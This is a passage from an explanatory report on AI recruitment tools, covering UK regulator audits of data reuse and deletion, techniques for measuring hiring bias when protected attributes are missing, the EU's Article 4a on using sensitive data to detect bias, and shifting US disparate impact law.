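The ICO found that most vendors reused the candidate information they received from employers to train, test and maintain their tools, and in several cases to develop other products. Many could not show that this reuse was compatible with the purpose for which they had collected the information.

The vendor's legal role affects who has to tell candidates how their data is used. Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor follows the controller's instructions. Several vendors called themselves processors although they trained one central model on candidate data from all their customers, which the ICO regards as a controller's decision. In one case, the vendor's privacy policy referred candidates to the employer's policy, which referred them back to the vendor's.

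Some vendors avoided the problem by giving each employer a separate version of the tool, trained only on that employer's candidates. This keeps to the original purpose and lets the employer adapt the tool. But each version has less data, so it covers small groups less well, and an employer that has always hired the same sort of person gets a model built on that history alone.

Several vendors also predicted candidates' gender and ethnicity, usually from names, to test their tools for bias. The predictions worked only for broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and the ICO judged them too inaccurate for the purpose. Under European and British law, even a predicted ethnicity is special category data, which has the strongest protection, but vendors did not always treat it that way, and candidates often did not know it existed. One vendor let recruiters use its predictions to filter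 candidates in or out by group. An outside firm tested that vendor's tool for bias using only artificial data.

### Retention

For most of the audited tools, the employer chose how long to keep candidates' data, usually one or two years after the vacancy closed. Several vendors with large candidate databases intended to keep profiles forever. One promised to delete them after a year but restarted that period whenever new information arrived, so most profiles never expired. A search for profiles first collected more than a year ago would have exposed this. Old profiles also make recommendations worse, because a person who was a junior accountant six years ago may now run the department.

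The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes similar faults outside recruiting. The board brings together the EU's data protection authorities, and 32 authorities took part in the exercise, which covered 764 organisations of all kinds. Some organisations, especially small ones, didn't know how long to keep data. One applied the longest period required for any of its activities to all of them. Others did better with a "data deletion matrix", a table that lists each type of data with its legal basis and time limit. An employer's matrix would have separate lines for CVs, interview notes and match scores, since it may need the notes to answer a complaint long after the scores are no longer useful.

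### Deletion

When a candidate asks a platform to delete her data, the platform may have more to delete than her CV. It may hold a list of skills that software extracted from the CV, a machine-written summary, an embedding in the search index, match scores for past vacancies, and her clicks in a training file. Recruiters may have downloaded her CV into their own systems. If staff delete the CV but leave the embedding, she can still turn up in a search.

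Stoyanovich and colleagues want deletion to be permanent and deep, affecting everything that depends on the deleted data. Few production systems keep enough provenance to trace all of these dependencies. Databases are also built to accumulate data, and removing one record can leave others pointing to something that no longer exists.

Deleted data often survives in backups. Engineers have good reasons not to alter backups, because they protect people's data after an attack or a failure. Half of the authorities that reported to the EDPB had concerns about how organisations handle erasure in backups. Many organisations wait until a newer backup overwrites the old one. That can be reasonable if it happens monthly and the organisation keeps a list of erasure requests and reapplies it whenever it restores an old copy. Otherwise, restoring the copy brings back data that people asked to have erased.

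Many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting it so that they can keep it for statistics. Some only mask part of a record or replace the name with a code, which does not meet the European legal standard for anonymisation. CVs are particularly hard to anonymise. Even without a name, a CV that lists a job as head of personnel at a small hospital from 2016 to 2021 and two previous employers probably fits only one person.

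Erasing a person's data is hardest after a model has been trained on it. Some researchers argue that the right to erasure extends to such models. Machine unlearning aims to remove a record's influence without retraining the whole model. One approach divides the training records among several smaller models and combines their predictions, so removing a person requires retraining only the model that used their record. If a million records are divided among 20 models, each model learns from 50,000 people, and a group that makes up 0.2% of the data has about 100 members in each. Unlearning can thus reduce accuracy for groups that already had too little data.

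Removing one person's data from a trained ranking model may benefit that person little, since one record among a million barely changes the model. Removal matters more when a vendor has to delete a large batch of unlawfully scraped profiles, or when a language model might repeat personal details. Stoyanovich and colleagues add that research on unlearning tends to ignore the cost of redeploying a changed model. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. But it accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model is still an open problem (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Recruiting tools built on those developers' models have the same problem.

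### When the law requires the data to stay

An organisation may refuse a request to erase personal data if another law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The EDPB found that some organisations did not know which duties applied to them, and that some failed to examine the specific legal obligation in each case, so they kept data too long. The Maltese data protection authority ordered a car insurer to delete the details of someone who had only asked for a quotation, because no law required the insurer to keep them. A rejected job applicant also has no contract but could still bring a discrimination claim, so an employer usually has a better reason than the insurer to delay deletion. Organisations may not ignore requests, however, and the Dutch authority fined a recruitment company €6,000 for doing so.

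Deleting applicants' data can also destroy evidence of bias. In the example with 50 men and 50 women, suppose the employer erases the data of ten of the 40 rejected women at their request. The file now has 40 women, 10 of them selected, so the women's selection rate rises from 20% to 25% and the impact ratio from 0.5 to 0.63. If the employer erases everyone it rejected, it can't calculate a selection rate.

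An employer can avoid much of this by saving totals before it deletes the records. A record that 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women were selected identifies nobody, and it is enough to calculate the impact ratio. Totals for small groups are riskier, because a total for the only woman over 60 who applied would describe one person. The employer also can't use totals to answer a question it didn't think of before deleting the records, such as whether the gap came from a requirement that the job didn't need.

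### After the British audits

The vendors fully accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations and partly accepted the rest. The ICO later checked on the organisations with the most serious remaining problems and confirmed that they had begun fixing them. In *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment*, one audited vendor, Sapia.ai, says that in late 2023 it stopped inferring special category data from names. The ICO has not published a second full audit to establish whether the other vendors carried out the recommendations they accepted.

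The ICO next spoke to more than 30 employers that had volunteered for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. Many were probably using software to reject or advance candidates without meaningful human involvement, and so needed more safeguards than they had. *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, also points out shortcomings in employers' risk assessments.

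The findings on bias monitoring were better. According to the ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, a chapter of that work, most of the tools asked candidates optional questions about their background at the end of the process, and employers used the answers only to monitor for bias. Many employers asked vendors about bias tests, ran trials, or monitored the tools through dashboards and monthly reviews. One employer, however, used a chat-based assessment that marked candidates green, amber or red, and there was no evidence that it regularly checked the tool for accuracy or bias, or counted how many candidates marked red were hired anyway.

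The ICO did not fully explore how far employers use candidates' data to train tools further, or how accurate the tools are, so it is unknown whether vendors have stopped the reuse that the 2024 audits criticised. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that the regulator also wrote to 16 organisations likely to use automated decisions, and that they committed to act on its recommendations. In the European Union, Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027.

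### What employers have tried

Some of these practices are already routine in recruiting, while others exist mainly in research.

| Practice | Status in hiring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting a minimum set of details | In use at most audited vendors | Auditors saw it, but did not measure its effect on fairness |
| Separate model for each employer | In use at some vendors | Auditors praised it, without comparing accuracy |
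| Optional questions about group membership | In use in most tools the ICO discussed with employers | Unknown how far people who skip them differ |
| Coverage checks | Proposal | Experiments improved accuracy for minority groups |
| Tracking groups through each step with mlinspect | Proposal | Working software, illustrated with Ann's imaginary platform |
| Labels that explain a ranking | Proposal | A label for university departments |
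| Machine unlearning | Proposal | Research methods that mostly leave out the cost of redeployment |

Even the practices in use have mostly been checked only for compliance. An auditor can confirm that a vendor deletes CVs after two years, but this doesn't show whether candidates are better off. Zhao and Wei found the same gap in research. None of the 40 works they coded directly evaluated privacy, so none could measure how protecting candidates' data affects the quality or fairness of recommendations.

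Outside researchers struggle to fill the gap because CVs contain so much sensitive information that few companies can share them. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics*, add that many studies of employee data do not discuss gender or racial diversity, which makes it hard to test those datasets for fairness. Some researchers have built substitute datasets from academic home pages and online professional networks. Like the vendors with scraped databases, they face the question of whether people who put their career details online agreed to this use.

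## How can bias be measured when protected attributes are missing?

To tell whether hiring software discriminates, an auditor compares groups of candidates, and so has to know which group each candidate belongs to. Employers and platforms often lack this information. Many candidates don't want to tell a company about their ethnicity or a disability when it might reject them for it. Employers are wary of holding the answers because a rejected applicant could argue that recruiters had used them, and because European privacy law restricts the use of special category data.

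The fear of misuse is reasonable. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, an account of LinkedIn's approach, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) warn that someone could identify people from supposedly anonymous results, or that a company could use data meant for fairness tests to discriminate. One vendor audited by the ICO had already let recruiters filter candidates by predicted ethnicity.

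Research datasets often lack protected attributes too. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 20 datasets from research on algorithmic hiring. Most of those that record gender allow only two values. Six record ethnicity, and none records disability, religion or sexual orientation. Researchers therefore can't use these datasets to test whether a ranking model marks down people with disabilities, however good their fairness measure is.

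| Method | How it works | Main source of error | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | Candidates answer optional questions | Few answer, and they may differ from the rest | The company holds real answers |
| Inference | Software guesses the group from name and address | Wrong guesses distort the gap | People get a label they never gave |
| LinkedIn's estimation | Software uses probabilities and encrypts them | Same as for inference | Lower, but members have to opt out |
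| Data donation | Volunteers give their data to a fairness project | Volunteers are not typical applicants | The project may hold whole careers |
| Synthetic CVs | A program generates fictitious people | They copy the faults of the data they imitate | Low |
| Secure multi-party computation | Two organisations each hold a masked part of the answer | Only willing people are in the data | Low, if the two don't collude |

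### Asking candidates

About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have answered its voluntary survey on race and ethnicity. At that rate, about 12 of a vacancy's 200 applicants would have answered. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this with statistical weighting, but Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected figures had the right direction but an unreliable size. The engineers would also have had to recalibrate the method for every AI system they tested.

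An employer that asks about protected attributes at the end of an application will probably get a response rate above 6%, but it still has to decide how to treat missing answers, and using software to fill them in can hide bias.

### Guessing from names and addresses

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and postcodes:

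P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of the same product over all groups

In an invented example with two groups, 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White. Her postcode is home to two in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying each group's surname share by its postcode share gives a ratio of 1.2 to 0.4, so the method estimates a 75% chance that she is Black.

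When race or ethnicity is estimated from surname and address, the address can outweigh the name. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives mock results in which a person called Washington with a Puerto Rican postcode has a 90% chance of being Hispanic. The method also assumes that surnames within a group don't vary by place, which fails for people called Kim in Los Angeles's Koreatown. It relies on the 2010 census and is less accurate for younger people, who make up much of the applicant pool for entry-level jobs. It can't detect disability, religion or sexual orientation.

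Wrong guesses about applicants' race usually make a gap in selection rates look smaller. Suppose 500 White and 500 Black people apply, and the employer selects 40% of the White applicants and 20% of the Black ones. Software that guesses race correctly for 80% of each group puts 400 White and 100 Black applicants in its "White" group. The employer selected 160 of those White applicants and 20 of those Black applicants, so the "White" group's selection rate is 36%. The "Black" group's rate is 24%, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

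| Correct guesses | "White" rate | "Black" rate | Measured gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| 80% | 36% | 24% | 12 points | 0.67 |
| 65% | 33% | 27% | 6 points | 0.82 |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 1.00 |

If an auditor guesses applicants' race, and the two groups have equal sizes and error rates, the measured gap in selection rates is the true gap times (2a − 1), where a is the share of correct guesses. At 65% accuracy, an employer that selects White applicants at twice the rate of the other group would pass the 0.8 rule of thumb. An auditor who knew a could correct the measured gap, but accuracy among census respondents may not match accuracy among applicants.

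Inferring race from names can also make a gap look larger than it is. Suppose an employer reacts to names, selecting 40% of applicants with typically White names and 20% of those with typically Black names, and 100 of the 500 applicants in each group have names typical of the other. The true selection rates are then 36% for White applicants and 24% for Black applicants, but software that sorts people by name would report 40% and 20%. Whether an inferred gap is too small or too large therefore depends on why the employer treats people differently, which the auditor seldom knows in advance.

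### LinkedIn's encrypted estimates

LinkedIn uses BISG without giving anyone a label. A member with a 75% chance of being Black counts as three-quarters of a Black member and a quarter of a member of other groups:

group's rate = sum of (probability × outcome) / sum of probabilities

This avoids recording a guess as a fact but does not remove the error. If the software gives each person in the two examples an 80% chance of belonging to the likelier group, the weighted rates are exactly right when the employer reacts to names. When the employer treats Black applicants worse whatever their names, the weighted gap is 7.2 points instead of 20, a larger error than sorting people into groups produces. Osoba and colleagues list bias in such estimates as a known limitation.

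Two teams at LinkedIn carry out the calculation. The AI fairness team holds the probabilities, and the product team holds the product's scores and outcomes.

1. The fairness team adds the survey answers to the BISG estimates. It first changes about 5% of the answers at random, so that nobody can be sure what any one person said.
2. Both teams encrypt the member IDs with their own keys. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so they can match records without seeing whose they are.
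3. The product team encrypts its outcomes in a form that others can add and multiply by known numbers without decrypting. The fairness team multiplies them by the probabilities and adds them up.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group, and both teams delete the data on individuals.

Members can opt out. Since both teams work for LinkedIn, the protocol protects members better against a curious employee or a leak than against LinkedIn deciding to combine the data. Airbnb and Meta use outside partners for similar measurements.

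Osoba and colleagues report results from two live systems. In one that ranks members, they found no significant sign that it placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members, whom they treated as one group, too low in the top six ranks. In the other, a job recommender, recommendation quality did not differ significantly between six groups. Every group's score was less than 80% of the score for the full test data, probably because LinkedIn leaves out residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. LinkedIn's test detects a difference only when confidence intervals don't overlap, but they can overlap even when the difference between groups is significant. Because of this and the shrinkage from BISG, the results are better evidence against a very large gap than against a moderate one.

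### Donated and synthetic data

In data donation, people volunteer their own data for a public purpose, such as testing hiring software. Because people describe themselves, donated data can include attributes that BISG cannot provide, such as disability and religion. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) points out that donation projects often tell volunteers too little about how their data will be used and protected. Volunteers can also be unrepresentative. The first round of recruitment for the paper's own survey produced a mostly White sample, so the researchers sought 300 more participants who were not White.

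Synthetic data imitate the statistical patterns of real people without describing any of them. An engineer can generate as many fictitious CVs from disabled applicants as a test needs, and the paired CVs in the audits described earlier show that fictitious applicants can be useful. But if the data used to train the generator under-record the achievements of disabled workers, the synthetic CVs will too. A dataset can therefore look diverse without adding any information about the groups it seems to include. Like the paired CVs, synthetic CVs also can't be used to measure how many real applicants from each group got an interview.

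### Counting without seeing the answers

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used it to measure pay gaps by gender and race without employers revealing their private figures.

In the version that He and colleagues describe for hiring, a candidate gives a sensitive detail to a trusted third party after the hiring process ends. The third party codes the detail as a number x, which could, for example, be 1 for members of an ethnic minority and 0 for everyone else. It then picks a random number r, sends one share, x + r, to the employer, and keeps the other, x − r. Half the sum of the two shares is x.

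| Applicant | x | r | Employer's share (x + r) | Third party's share (x − r) | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 38 | −36 | yes |
| B | 0 | −12 | −12 | 12 | no |
| C | 1 | 54 | 55 | −53 | no |
| D | 0 | 8 | 8 | −8 | yes |
| E | 1 | −41 | −40 | 42 | yes |
| Total | 3 | | 49 | −43 | |

Suppose each of five applicants picks a secret random number and has a group value of 1 if they belong to the minority and 0 if they don't. They send the employer the group value plus the random number, and send a second party the group value minus the random number. The employer sees 38 for applicant A, which could be 1 + 37 or 0 + 38. Each party adds up the numbers it received and reveals only the total. The random numbers cancel when the two totals are added, so half the result is the number of minority applicants. The totals for all five applicants are 49 and −43, which gives 3. The totals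 for the people interviewed are 6 and −2, which gives 2. The employer therefore interviewed two of the three minority applicants and one of the two others, without learning who belonged to which group.

The arithmetic is exact, which matters for small groups. The main alternative, differential privacy, adds random noise to the results. He and colleagues cite a test in which fairness measures stayed accurate with 1,000 people at a moderate level of protection but needed more than 5,000 at a stronger level, and few vacancies have that many applicants.

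The protocol still has weak points. The third party sees each answer before splitting it, so candidates have to trust the third party to delete the original, unless their own devices do the splitting. If the employer and the third party pool their shares, they can recover every answer. An employer that requested a total for a single applicant would learn that person's ethnicity, so the parties need to enforce a minimum group size. The protocol also doesn't fill in data for candidates who decline to answer.

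### Would candidates take part?

He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in countries covered by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and analysed 795 responses. They explained the protocol with pictures, and participants had to pass a short test before continuing. Each participant then made five choices, each time picking one of two versions of a data-sharing scheme or neither. The versions differed in seven features, such as who stores the data and what the candidate is paid. Participants also ranked the seven features and rated each option on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

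Splitting the data between organisations, in addition to anonymising and encrypting it, raised the average rating from 76 to 86. Participants preferred research centres (77) to commercial companies (57) as the third party, and preferred regulators or auditors (74) to makers of hiring software (64) to collect the data. They rated schemes higher when these collected qualifications and hiring decisions as well as demographic details, perhaps because they thought such schemes would be more useful. Participants who were not White were more willing than White participants to share data with only basic protection (80 against 74). This is encouraging because audits for ethnic bias depend on their data.

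People ranked privacy protection first among the features and payment near the bottom, but when they chose between schemes, payment had the most influence and privacy protection came fourth. The average rating was 40 for a scheme that paid nothing and 80 for one that offered a $5 gift card. Paying people would therefore probably raise participation, but it might also weaken the legal claim that they consented freely.

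These ratings don't predict how many people would take part. Nobody in the study gave sensitive data to an employer's scheme, all the participants had signed up to a paid-survey website, and 74% had a university-level education. Applicants who have just been rejected may feel differently about helping the company.

### The European rule on using sensitive data to find bias

The GDPR forbids the use of special category data unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not in this category, so the ban mainly affects audits for ethnicity, disability, religion and sexual orientation. Explicit consent is one exception, but He and colleagues cite arguments that consent in hiring may never be freely given, because a job seeker can hardly refuse a prospective employer. Another exception, for matters of substantial public interest, requires a basis in law. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act provided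 that basis by letting vendors of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The EU has since widened this rule through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which deleted Article 10(5) and put its conditions into a new Article 4a. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. A company that relies on Article 4a must meet all six conditions.

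| Condition in Article 4a | What it would mean for a hiring audit |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The vendor has to explain why fictitious CVs are not enough |
| Technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Ethnicity sits apart from the CV, under a code |
| Strict controls and records of access | Recruiters cannot open the file |
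| No other party receives or accesses the data | An outside auditor apparently cannot have a copy |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A later audit may need new data |
| Records of why the use was strictly necessary | A regulator can check the reasons |

The ban on access by other parties is hard to apply in recruitment, because the employer usually knows its applicants while the vendor controls the model. Secure multi-party computation might avoid this problem, but the text is unclear on whether a masked share counts as the data themselves.

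Article 10(5) covered only vendors of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to employers that use these systems, and to companies that make or use other AI, without obliging them to look for bias. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the extension is justified because bias can also come from the way an organisation uses a system. This is true of hiring, where the employer sets the filters and cut-offs. The recitals also state that companies should be able to start testing for bias before the rules for high-risk recruitment systems apply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives that date as 2 December 2027.

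In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wanted to limit this wider permission to cases where the use is strictly necessary and the risk of harm from bias is serious enough, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The final text requires strict necessity, and employers must also show that the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, though in hiring almost any bias against a protected group would qualify. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, still concludes that the law weakens or complicates the safeguards. The conditions carried over, so the stronger objection is that many more companies may now hold such data. The European Disability Forum's briefing (EDF, 2026) also calls the change problematic, although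 disability is missing from all 20 research datasets.

A separate proposal to amend the GDPR had not become law by December 2026, unlike Article 4a. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the proposed Article 9(2)(k) would cover sensitive data that end up in AI training sets, whereas Article 4a covers deliberate use to find bias. The amendment would therefore do little for auditors. Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, still described it as a proposal in mid-November.

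## What does United States law require?

American employers may ask candidates about race and sex, and many do to monitor their hiring. Federal law restricts how they use the answers, as well as selection methods that exclude one group more than another without good reason. The main statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, binds employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. Courts recognise two kinds of Title VII violation.

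### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. An employer that told its software to rank men first would be liable. Employers rarely admit this motive, so cases often proceed in steps. First the applicant shows that they were qualified and that the rejection looks suspicious. The employer then gives a lawful reason, and the applicant tries to prove that the reason is a pretext.

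Claims that require proof of intent are a poor fit for biased software. Amazon's abandoned CV-screening system marked down the names of women's colleges because of patterns in old CVs, without anyone having to intend it. Disparate impact covers such cases because it applies when a neutral practice excludes one group more than others and the employer can't justify it. Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that staff must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is therefore illegal unless business necessity justifies it.

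The Supreme Court established the doctrine in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, which excluded more Black workers, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that this did not save the requirements. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim now proceeds in three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, summarises:

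1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In the earlier example of software that rejects everyone without a degree, the plaintiff would point to the gap in selection rates. A hospital could easily justify the rule for doctors, but a call centre probably could not. If the call centre justified the rule to the court, the plaintiff might propose a short skills test that predicts performance equally well and narrows the gap.

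Disparate impact is harder to prove when a model combines hundreds of inputs, because a plaintiff normally has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if its elements can't be separated, so an applicant may be able to challenge the ranking itself. An employer also can't defend a biased ranking by hiring evenly at the end, because the Supreme Court held in Connecticut v. Teal (1982) that a fair overall result does not excuse a test that unfairly removes people earlier.

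*Hiring as Exploration* shows how the third step could work. Its exploring model did better than the firm's recruiters on both diversity and hiring rate, so a plaintiff challenging the recruiters' screening could offer it as the better alternative. A plaintiff challenging the conventional model would have more trouble, because the exploring model's hiring rate was somewhat lower than the conventional model's and the employer would argue that it is not equally effective.

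A plaintiff who proves only disparate impact can win back pay and a court order, but not the compensatory or punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. A single rejected applicant may find that too little to justify an expensive case, which is one reason these claims usually come from groups.

### Age and disability

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in Smith v. City of Jackson (2005), but an employer can defend itself by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Two federal appeals courts, based in Chicago and Atlanta, have held that only existing employees can bring such claims, so a rejected older applicant in the states those courts cover has to prove intentional discrimination.

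The Americans with Disabilities Act is more useful to an individual. It forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, a person with a disability unless the criteria are job related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant whom software rejects because of a two-year gap for cancer treatment can therefore challenge the rejection without selection rates for disabled applicants, which hardly any employer could supply. The Act also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations.

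### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group, but not age or disability.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can be unlawful if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may mean nothing if the numbers are small. Suppose software advances 1,000 of 10,000 men and 900 of 10,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. A large platform can therefore pass the rule and still face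 a serious claim. The earlier list of ten applicants fails the rule but is too short to establish much.

A ratio below 0.8 meets only part of the plaintiff's burden at the first step, so it does not establish a violation by itself. An employer can still be liable if the ratio is above 0.8.

### The federal retreat since April 2025

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces these laws. In April 2025 President Trump ordered it and other agencies to deprioritise disparate impact enforcement, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The law firm Jackson Lewis has since reported that the EEOC would halt its disparate impact investigations.

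In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the commission's approach was constitutional. On 9 June the office said it was not. It reasons that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so employers who fear liability will choose people by race. It argues that because the government may not itself discriminate by race, it may not push employers to do so. To avoid this, the office reads Title VII narrowly, presuming that employment practices are job related and requiring plaintiffs to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and to bring specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

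If courts accepted this, few ranking models would fail, because a score trained on past hires nearly always has some plausible connection to the job. A model that rewards playing high school lacrosse might be an exception. But the presumption fits poorly with the 1991 Act, which requires the employer to demonstrate that its practice is job related. The office also quotes a line about resolving a tension with "our colorblind Constitution," but that line comes from a 2026 Supreme Court decision on voting districts, and the office inserted the references to disparate impact and Title VII.

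The EEOC has been dismantling its older rules and guidance as well.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | Rescinds two documents nearly 40 years old |
| 6 July 2026 | Rescinds its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action |
| 23 July 2026 | Proposes to end employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforces |
| October 2026 | Votes to rescind 2012 guidance on screening by criminal record |
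| December 2026 | Votes to end the workforce reports |

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) and another law firm, Ogletree, are the sources for the first two steps. The EEOC (2026) published the July proposal, and Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reported the October vote. Hsu's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reported that the final vote was 2–1. For six decades, the commission had used companies' reports on workers' race to look for signs of discrimination. The reports describe employees, so they could not have directly exposed a biased ranking of applicants, but they could help investigators decide where to look.

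The EEOC may rescind the Uniform Guidelines next. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would remove the EEOC's version of the four-fifths rule but would not change the statute.

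The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, so private plaintiffs can still sue. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. The commission can then issue a notice that lets the applicant sue, whether or not it has investigated.

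Applicants lose an investigator with the power to demand an employer's records. Those records matter because a disparate impact claim needs thousands of hiring outcomes, and a rejected applicant knows only their own. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) also predicts that employers will use the Justice Department's arguments in court. States may make up for some of the loss. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance calling the disparate impact doctrine valid and enforceable, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026).

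### Why re-ranking by group is risky

An employer that discovers a gap might want to re-rank its lists with DetGreedy. In the earlier example list, the qualified man in fifth place lost his contact with the recruiter because of this re-ranking. He could argue that this was disparate treatment, since the software moved him because of his sex.

The 1991 Act makes his case stronger. In the 1980s the US Employment Service scored job seekers on an aptitude test and reported each person's rank within their own racial group, which was known as race norming. Congress banned it in broad terms. When selecting or referring candidates, nobody may adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. DetGreedy leaves the scores unchanged but alters the results. The ban applies only if a recommender's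 score is an "employment related test". A score for applicants' CVs looks much like one. This is less clear for a search of people who never applied, though a plaintiff's lawyer would point to the word "referring".

In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done much better. Minority candidates' pass rates were about half those of white candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. The Supreme Court still ruled against the city. An employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the gap in pass rates, the city needed evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. A recruiter who reorders a finished list because too few women are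 near the top is in a similar position to New Haven.

In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that her employer had passed her over in favour of gay colleagues. Some appeals courts had required plaintiffs from majority groups to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. The case did not involve software, but it means that men and white applicants can challenge a re-ranked list under the same standard as anyone else.

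### Which fairness measures remain lawful?

Some employers might defend re-ranking as affirmative action. In United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979) and Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), the Supreme Court allowed voluntary plans that addressed a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. It has not overruled either case. But the EEOC has withdrawn its guidelines on such plans, and re-ranking that applies an automatic minimum to every vacancy, whatever the job's history, goes further than the flexible plan in Johnson.

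A better argument relies on timing. In Ricci, the Court accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. The legal scholar Pauline Kim applies this to software, arguing that employers may audit a model and revise it for future use because the revision doesn't take away a place that an identifiable person has already earned. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion conflicts even with this argument, because it treats a neutral change made to alter racial balance as intentional discrimination against the group that loses. If a court agreed, an employer could break the law by dropping an unnecessary degree requirement to recruit more Black applicants.

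The table applies these cases to the methods described earlier. No court appears to have ruled on most of these methods, so the last column is an interpretation of the law, and the result may depend on the facts of a particular case.

| Measure | Role of sex or race | Likely position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Compares results by group | Lawful, and evidence for or against the employer later |
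| Dropping a requirement the job doesn't need | None for any candidate | Strong defence, though the federal government may object to the motive |
| Choosing the less biased of two equally accurate models before use | Compares models | Good defence under Ricci |
| Reweighing or adversarial training | Used in training, not in ranking a candidate | Unsettled |
| Extra points or a lower cut-off for one group | Changes a person's result | Forbidden for employment related tests |
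| DetGreedy with targets by sex or race | Changes a person's place | High risk |

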